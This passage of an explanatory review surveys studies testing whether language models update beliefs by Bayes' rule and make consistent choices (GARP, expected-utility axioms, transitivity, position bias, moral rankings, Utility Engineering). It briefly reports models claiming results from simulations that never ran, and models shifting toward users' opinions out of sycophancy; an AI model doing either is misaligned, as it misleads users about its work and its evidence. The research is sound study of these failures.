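Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculated prior odds, likelihoods and posterior odds from models' token probabilities. In one of their ten categories, the text introduces a conversation about literature and ends "My favourite author is". The relative probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words give the prior odds. The researchers then insert a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" and measure the odds again to get the posterior. For the likelihoods, they put each author's name first and measure the probability that the words "social observers" follow.

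If the model follows Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The researchers compared the two in 6,460 cases and called the correlation between them the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*. The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

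A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so the study also reports the slope of the actual changes against the warranted ones, which should be 1. The slope ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, the noise in the gearbox example would raise a credence of 0.2 to only 0.30. Even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

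Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little. Random error in the measured likelihoods would flatten the slope even for a model that updated perfectly, and the probability of an exact phrase only roughly indicates the probability of its meaning. "Social observers" might be improbable after "Jane Austen" only because few people would put it that way. The models were also all small and had been trained only to predict text. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) calculated posteriors from models' own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, and found that the models did not consistently follow Bayes' rule.

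### Bingo cages and old trials

The classic test with a known answer uses two bingo cages. Suppose two thirds of the balls in cage A are red and half the balls in cage B are red. The experimenter rolls a die and uses cage A if it shows 1 or 2, and cage B otherwise. He draws six balls, replacing each one before drawing the next, and four are red. This result is 1.4 times as probable from cage A as from cage B, so someone who ignores the die would choose A, with a credence of 0.58. But the die makes the prior odds on A 0.5, so the posterior odds are 0.7 and B is the better choice, with a probability of 0.59.

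Mu and colleagues reanalysed experiments of this kind with several hundred people and repeated them with OpenAI's models. They scored each subject's *efficiency*, which is the subject's chance of choosing the correct cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. People averaged 96%, although only about half of them had beliefs that roughly followed Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5 (2022) scored 75%, GPT-4 scored 93% and GPT-4o (2024) scored 99%.

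High efficiency is easier to reach than it looks. Even the wrong choice in the example above has an efficiency of 0.41/0.59, or 70%, and mistakes in closer cases lower efficiency even less. GPT-3.5 did badly by that standard because, as its written reasoning showed, it left out the prior, a mistake psychologists have often observed in people. GPT-4's answers usually identified Bayes' rule as the right method but contained algebra errors, and GPT-4o made far fewer of these errors.

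Problems about cages and dice make it clear which rule to use and supply all the numbers. Cheng and colleagues used messier evidence, from transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Another model had rated how strongly each piece of testimony supported guilt, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. The tested models saw only the testimony. Without any instruction about how to update, the larger ones, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave probabilities of guilt that correlated moderately with the calculated posteriors. The order of the evidence still made some difference, which it would not for a perfect Bayesian. When asked, the larger models could also follow non-Bayesian rules, such as Grether's with a low weight on the prior. How a model updates therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a result obtained with one set of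 instructions may not hold with another.

### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues' coherence tests found far fewer contradictions within a conversation than between conversations. They also built two environments in which a model has to update many times in a row, each with a different kind of reference posterior.

In their version of Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals but doesn't know which animals are on the list. After each answer, it estimates how well every candidate it has thought of fits the whole history, and these estimates, scaled to sum to 1, are its posterior. The model may add new animals as it goes, which strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow for. The researchers calculate the reference from the model's own likelihoods by multiplying together, for each animal, the probabilities it gives to each separate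 answer. A model that thought bats were birds would rule out bats on learning that the animal was a mammal. It would pass this test, because the reference would contain the same mistake, but it would lose the game if the animal was a bat.

The other environment, ProteinWorld, has a fixed answer. Filbry and colleagues generated five imaginary worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave them invented names so that a model couldn't rely on anything it had learned. The prompt states the prior and the probability of each result for each class. The model chooses experiments, reads the results and reports a probability for every class. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so they have to be estimated by simulation.

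The researchers measured errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It takes the logarithm of the correct probability divided by the stated one for each hypothesis, and averages these logarithms, weighted by the correct probabilities. In the gearbox example, where the correct posterior is 0.43, a stated posterior of 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.06, while a stated 0.01 gives 1.30. The divergence is large when a model dismisses a hypothesis too early, which Filbry and colleagues regard as the worse mistake in science.

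Without a reasoning mode, all five open models tested had large errors in both environments after only a few pieces of evidence. The newer models often picked out the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. The older models did no better than guessing.

The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld when that mode was on, however many results they had seen. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. They often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens. Reasoning improved results less in Twenty Questions, though Google's Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

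Reasoning alone wasn't enough for the hard version. The models identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and some reported results from simulations that never took place. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its errors fell almost to zero. A user who sees only the final probabilities couldn't easily tell whether they came from a real simulation or an invented one.

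Filbry and colleagues measured the effect of bad updates by comparing the probability each model assigned to the true answer with the probability assigned by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. Without reasoning, the gap grew to more than 30 percentage points for every model in both environments, and the weaker models almost never identified the animal. Part of the gap arises indirectly, because a model with the wrong beliefs also chooses less informative experiments and so has worse evidence to update on in the next round. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, as did Gemini with Python in the hard version.

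These results suggest that models that answer immediately fail more because they lack space to work through the problem than because they lack understanding. They don't show that reasoning models can find good likelihoods on their own, because ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods and Twenty Questions doesn't check whether the model's beliefs about animals are accurate.

### Predictable changes of mind

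For most real questions, nobody can write down the likelihoods. The martingale property offers a test that doesn't need them. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models forecasting questions, contentious opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

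change in credence = *M* × prior credence + a constant

The slope *M* is the *Martingale Score*, which is zero if changes can't be predicted from the prior. A slope of 0.1 means that the average change at each step is 0.06 higher for a credence of 0.8 than for a credence of 0.2.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for conference papers and 0.10 for contentious opinions. He et al. call this *belief entrenchment*, because reasoning mostly moved the models further towards their initial leaning. Telling them to think critically hardly helped. In forecasting, the combinations with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores.

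The slopes are a warning sign, but they don't prove faulty updating, because the martingale property concerns what the agent itself expects. In the car example, the repair records show that a third of the cars are faulty, while the buyer assumes a fifth. She will therefore hear a noise more often than she expects, on half of all test drives, and her credence will rise from 0.2 to an average of 0.23 even if she follows Bayes' rule perfectly. An observer who knew the records could predict this rise. Similarly, a timid forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time will tend to raise it as evidence comes in. A positive slope can therefore come from a badly calibrated starting point as well as from stubborn reasoning.

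Random error in measuring the credences pushes the slope downward, because if the judge rates a prior too high, the next change will look too low. The positive slopes that He and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to come from noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of models that plan experiments, corrects for this error by using the previous round's belief to stand in for the current one, so that the same error doesn't enter both sides of the equation.

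Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the property without outside evidence by instructing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Those answers add no new information about the question, so the probabilities should stay where they started when averaged over many sequences, although they may move in any single sequence. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Further training also reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

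A model's probabilities must settle down to satisfy the martingale property, but settling down doesn't guarantee it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is still milder than that of *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, which found violations in three experiments with artificial data. Kim and colleagues' result also creates a practical problem for anyone who reads a credence from the first answer's token probabilities, because the model's settled probabilities may differ.

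### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

In many conversations, a model has to infer what the user wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) studied this with a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which flight the user preferred. There are 624 possible users with different tastes, few enough for a computer program, called the Bayesian Assistant, to track the exact probability of each by Bayes' rule. After each round, the researchers tested every model on 100 new sets of flights.

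Most models learned almost nothing after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often default to simple assumptions, such as everyone wanting the cheapest option. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned to imitate an assistant that already knew the user's tastes and was always right, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations; random guessing would get 33%.

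| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37 | 37 |
| Trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 36 | 38 |
| Trained on correct answers | 48 | 62 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37 | 37 |
| Trained on correct answers | 43 | 53 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 55 | 68 |
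| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from correct answers because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet. Two users can make the same first choice and want different flights in the next round, so a model trained on correct answers gets conflicting examples for the same evidence. The Bayesian Assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence, and that recommendation is the best that the evidence supports.

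The training also improved performance on hotel recommendations and on a shopping task with real products, for which the researchers had no exact Bayesian solution. What the models learned evidently applied beyond flights.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined the internals of these models, mainly Gemma, to find out what the training had changed. The version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Using probes, they could read an estimate of the user's tastes from the middle layers of both versions, but more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian guesses.

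They then tested whether the networks used these estimates. They overwrote part of the internal state with the pattern for a particular taste, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52. The second model had information about the user in its activations but seemed to make little use of it.

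To separate the quality of each model's beliefs from the quality of its choices, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the tastes that probes had decoded from each network and calculated the best flight from them by formula. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so its remaining mistakes came mostly from its beliefs. For the other model, the formula raised agreement from 69% to 78%. These figures depend on how well the probes work, because beliefs that a probe misses would look like beliefs the model doesn't have. Even so, they show why we can't tell from a wrong recommendation alone whether a model has misjudged its user or has judged correctly and chosen badly.

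### When the evidence is the user's opinion

Suppose the buyer now tells a chatbot about the noise and adds, "I believe the gearbox is faulty." The chatbot had put the chance of a fault at 0.43 and raises it to 0.6. This could be *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, or a proper update, since people's opinions are often evidence.

By Bayes' rule, how far the chatbot should update depends on how much more likely she would be to express the opinion if it were true than if it were false. If she is a mechanic who would say so with probability 0.8 about a faulty gearbox and 0.2 about a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the chatbot should raise its probability to 0.75. If she is a nervous buyer for whom those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.45, it should raise it only slightly, to 0.45. The answer 0.6 is right only if the ratio is 2.

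Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate warranted revision from sycophancy. They used three kinds of uncertain question: how a conversation such as a negotiation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a given culture. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence under three conditions. In the first, nobody expressed an opinion. In the second, a third party with a common first name believed that the outcome would occur. In the third, the user believed it. They took the shift from the first condition to the second as an estimate of how much the model responds to an opinion regardless of whether the user holds it, and counted any further shift in the third as sycophancy.

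The table gives the average shifts in log-odds when the models wrote out a single percentage.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a third party's. For the smallest Llama, the extra weight was enough to raise a probability of 50% to 76%. GPT-4o-mini also changed its estimates a good deal, but most of the change occurred whether the opinion came from the user or the third party. A test without the third party would have counted all of it as sycophancy.

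The comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally well informed, which is often untrue. A user who describes a negotiation may have taken part in it, which would justify giving her opinion more weight than a stranger's, but she may also be too involved to judge it fairly.

Atwell and colleagues' second measure shows whether the user's opinion moves a model closer to its own Bayesian posterior or further away. They calculate that posterior from the model's stated prior and its stated probabilities for the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. For the moral questions and the conversations, the evidence is a short scenario written by another model, and for the cultural questions it is the country. They never ask how likely the user would be to hold her opinion if it were true or false, so the reference posterior is the same whether or not the prompt contains an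 opinion, as if every opinion had a likelihood ratio of 1.

This makes one of their main findings less informative than it appears. They report that the user's opinion increases the error of models that had already overestimated the outcome, and usually reduces the error of those that had underestimated it. But if a probability is already above a fixed reference and the opinion pushes it higher, the error has to grow. The errors without any opinion are more striking, because they show that most of the misupdating had nothing to do with pleasing the user. The models' stated posteriors typically missed the ones calculated from their own numbers by 20 to 45 percentage points, and adding the user's opinion changed that figure by no more than about 6 points on average.

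The same gap affects the remedy they propose. They trained the smallest Llama on the answers that best matched its own calculated posteriors, with the same target in all three conditions. The further shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model therefore treated the two more equally largely because it now shifted towards third parties' opinions too. If the training had worked as intended, the model's answers would not have shifted for anyone's opinion, including the mechanic's.

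A fuller test would ask the model how likely this user is to express this opinion if it is true and if it is false, and include both answers in the calculation. That would account for both experts and nervous buyers. But a sycophantic model might also overrate its users' reliability, and its posterior would then be perfectly consistent with its own likelihoods. To detect that, researchers would need a record of how often such users are right.

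## Consistent choice: transitivity, revealed preference and expected utility

A model can judge its user's tastes correctly and still recommend the wrong flight, so researchers need to test its choices separately. Like the coherence checks, these tests need no answer key, because the researcher checks only whether a single stable ranking of the options could have produced all the choices.

### Cycles and the money pump

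The basic requirement is *transitivity*, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose a model that manages a user's savings prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes how a trader could exploit such preferences. The model starts with A, swaps it for C, then swaps C for B. The trader now offers A in return for B and a small fee. Since the model prefers A to B, it pays. It now has the fund it started with and less money, and the trader can begin again.

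As an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, the money pump has three premises:

1. An agent accepts any trade that gives her something she prefers, even for a small fee.
2. If her preferences form a cycle, a series of such trades takes her back to where she began, with less money.
3. Preferences that expose her to such a loss are irrational.

The usual objection is to premise 1. An agent who foresees the exploitation may refuse to trade, and so keep both her money and her cyclic preferences. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, observes that objections of this kind show how to escape exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. They also have less force for a language model if each offer arrives in a separate conversation, because the model has no record of the earlier trades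 and can't detect the pattern.

The argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Imagine a row of coffees, each very slightly sweeter than the one before. Someone who can't taste the difference between neighbours, but prefers the first cup to the last, violates transitivity. She has no reason to pay for any swap between neighbours, so the simple money pump doesn't work on her. Gustafsson and others have proposed more elaborate pumps for such cases.

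Cycles are a problem even when nobody is trading. A user who asks the model for the best of the three funds can't get a satisfactory answer, because the model prefers another fund to any it could name.

### Inferring preferences from spending

Economists usually infer people's preferences from what they buy rather than asking them to rank things. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, since she could have bought the other and had money left over.

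The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions among these comparisons. If a chain of them leads from basket X to basket Y, the shopper must not have bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. Here a model with $10 to spend breaks the rule in two purchases:

| Price of apples and pears | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
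| $2 and $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left. Its first purchase therefore reveals a preference for two apples and four pears, and its second reveals the opposite preference.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all, in the sense that each basket has the highest utility the budget allowed. ("Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, rises with the quantity of each good and is concave, so that extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate.) The theorem includes a method of checking. The tester looks for a utility *u* for each basket and a positive number λ for each purchase, the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for any two purchases *s* and *t*:

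*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − amount spent on purchase *t*)

In the example, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both times. The second basket must therefore have a lower utility than the first, and the first a lower utility than the second, which is impossible.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers usually report the *critical cost efficiency index* as well. They count a comparison only if the rejected basket cost no more than some fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the counted comparisons don't contradict one another, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, the rejected baskets cost 80% of the budget. At any *e* above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, each rejected basket only just counts as affordable, which is compatible with the model liking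 both baskets equally, so the index is 0.8.

An inconsistent set of choices can also score 1, as Andrews warns. Suppose the model had bought 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears the second time. That basket would have cost exactly $10 at the first prices, so the two purchases would still break GARP. But even the slightest reduction in *e* removes the first comparison, which resolves the contradiction, so the score is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws the prices at random.

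### Few budgets, little power

A shopper with no preferences, who picks a random point on each budget line, would probably pass the test with apples and pears. She fails only if she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples when apples are cheap and fewer than 3⅓ pears when pears are cheap. Each has a probability of one third, so she fails one time in nine. If the two budgets had differed in size but had the same prices, she could not have failed.

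More budgets give a consumer more chances to make inconsistent choices. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, simulated random shoppers with 25 budgets for two goods and found that 99.9% of them violated GARP. In the data on real people used by Aguiar and Kashaev's *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP exactly over 50 budgets. A pass rate therefore means little without the number of budgets and the pass rate of random choosers on the same budgets.

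Chen and colleagues used their 25 budgets to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Depending on the version of the task, it divided 100 points between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to people. The table shows the average efficiency index.

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
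|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the original prompt, which stated prices as "1 point = X units", between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs contained no violation. When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, leaving the budgets unchanged, the model became much less consistent and mostly no longer bought less of a good when its price rose. It also did worse when it had to pick from a list of eleven baskets. People's scores fell too, but by less.

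The utility functions that best fitted GPT-3.5's choices also give reason to doubt that its high scores showed settled tastes. They were nearly identical in all four settings, with weights on the two goods within 0.012 of 0.5. Few people would trade meat against tomatoes in the same way as their own money against a stranger's. The model may have applied one rule for responding to prices, whatever it was buying.

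### The axioms of expected utility

Afriat's theorem concerns baskets whose contents are certain. For gambles, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks her options by expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
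- *Continuity*: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- *Independence*: her preference between two gambles stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

Reasonable people break independence more often than any other axiom. Suppose someone prefers $20 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $20. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options. If $0 has a utility of zero, her first choice implies that *u*(20) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(30). Her second implies that 0.25 × *u*(20) is less than 0.2 × *u*(30), so *u*(20) is less than 0.8 × *u*(30). No utility function fits both choices. She might reply that certainty is worth something in itself, and some theorists would agree. Defenders of the axiom can answer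 with another money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains a money pump for completeness, but only something close to one for continuity.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice, reversing the options the second time, and counted a changed preference as a violation. One of their transitivity tests compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and staying silent, where truth and silence each result in a death. Models using a reasoning mode followed the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models not using a reasoning mode fail such basic requirements so often that there is no sound basis for using these models in economic settings.

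The tests of independence and continuity are too easy to show much. In the independence example, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain and offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A model could pass by picking the larger prize and still break the axiom like the person who prefers the certain $20. For continuity, the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose in steps of five percentage points. It passed if it switched to the gamble once and didn't switch back. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't test the continuity axiom, which, as Andrews notes, places no restriction on a finite list of choices.

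It is also unclear whether the answers express preferences. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20 and $30, its written reasoning ended with "Indifferent" because it could not receive money, but its final answer was $30.

### Noise and real cycles

A model that samples its answers may choose differently each time, so a single cycle proves little. A chooser who has the fixed ranking A, B, C but picks the wrong option in 20% of comparisons will produce a cycle 16% of the time when asked about each pair once (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 in one direction plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 in the other). Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, and so would pass three quarters of such tests.

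Researchers therefore test the probabilities of choosing each option. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two standards. *Weak stochastic transitivity* suits a chooser with one ranking who makes mistakes. If she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least half the time. The *mixture model* suits a chooser who has several rankings and draws one of them for each choice. With up to five options, her probabilities fit this model if and only if every three options satisfy

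P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Choice probabilities can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting the mixture model, and vice versa. If a language model always chooses A over B and B over C, but A over C only half the time, it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. It doesn't fit the mixture model, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for the same three choices fit the mixture model but violate weak stochastic transitivity. These are the probabilities in Goldstein's example of circular preferences, so a language model can pass the mixture test even when its most probable answers form a cycle.

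Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 on gambles from human experiments, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 against an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They made 600 statistical comparisons between a transitive model and one that allowed any pattern of choices. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from one prompt format, which gave the chance of winning as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize.

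These results are weaker evidence of consistent choice than they look, because Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would seem to choose each gamble in a pair exactly half the time, so it would meet both standards perfectly.

### When the first option wins

*Position bias* is a preference for an option because of its place in the list or its label. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured it in twelve models without a reasoning mode. The models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to answer with a single letter.

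Buchanan and Foster point out that token sampling is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice. The network computes a score, or *logit*, for every token. Sampling from the resulting probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The logits therefore act as utilities, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. With open models, researchers can read the logits directly, which removes the sampling noise without repeating questions. Because logits are numbers, those from a single prompt always give a consistent ranking, so cycles can arise only between prompts.

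When the two options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of their probability on one of the two letters. To remove this bias from the other tests, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X over Y adds 1 to X's lead in logits, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's lead. The first option then leads by 3 + 1 = 4 when X comes first, and by 3 − 1 = 2 when Y does. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is the model's preference for X without the position bias.

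After this correction, the models were very consistent. All twelve always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. On transitivity, eleven scored between 0.957 and 1, where coin-tossing would score 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857, which Buchanan and Foster omit from their summary of the range. The models had answered without reasoning, so the result is hard to reconcile with Tak and colleagues' conclusion about such models. The discrepancy may be partly because Tak and colleagues counted a change of answer between the two orders as a violation, whereas the correction averages it out.

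Position bias can have economic consequences, although Buchanan and Foster argue that it has none because it governs the choice only when the portfolios are identical. The model in their example would choose X with a probability of 98% if X came first, and Y with a probability of 88% if Y came first. A trader who controlled the order could therefore get the model to swap X for Y and then pay a small fee to swap back. This money pump needs only two options and doesn't require a cycle in the preferences corrected for position bias.

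The models did worst on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two, so nobody has reason to choose it. Adding it should not change the odds between the original two. A model scored 1 if the odds stayed the same, and scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even choice into 94% against 6%. Buchanan and Foster suspect that position bias causes these failures too, but their results support this only weakly. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.327 despite having little position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.802 despite an extreme bias.

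A change in the odds doesn't always change the preferred option. If the model already strongly favours X, adding a useless third portfolio may make no visible difference. The effect matters when the options are close, because a seller could then add a bad offer to make one of the good ones look better.

### Ranking moral wrongs

A portfolio in these tests consists of two numbers, and any fixed formula for combining them gives a transitive ranking, but there is no such formula for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, and care for people's bodies or for their feelings. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both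 orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 questions per model, or 60 sets across the five models. The models ran without reasoning, and the researchers read the choice probabilities from the first token.

A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven options only about 0.2% of the time. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight sets, and only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, six of which met the 90% standard.

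Reversing the order of the two situations in each pair changed the ranking, or the violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast rated physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs, but rated it the second least bad when the order was reversed. Position bias can also create a ranking. If the pairs always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation will appear to rank them in that sequence, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking.

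Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, as studies of moral judgment often do. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it in all 12 sets.

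This matters for the portfolio results because Buchanan and Foster also averaged over the two orders before they tested for cycles. Their measure was also more lenient because it gave the share of triples without a cycle, whereas a moral set failed if any of its 35 triples contained one. Averaging is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what a model favours with the effect of position removed, but a user who asks a moral question once, with the options in one order, gets an answer that still contains the bias.

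## Values inferred from consistent choices

A ranking that fits a model's choices summarises what the model picked. Calling that ranking the model's values is a stronger claim, because a person's values help us predict what they will do in new situations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make this stronger claim about language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025), and they find some of the values alarming.

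### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each prompt ten times, presented each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, and pooled the answers.

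To turn the choices into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with a variance σ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the chance of choosing *x* is 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

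The fitted utilities better predicted the choices of models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam, and preference cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, later repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues found other signs that the utilities were more than a summary of the models' choices. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The largest models also tended to follow their utilities when they answered freely. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

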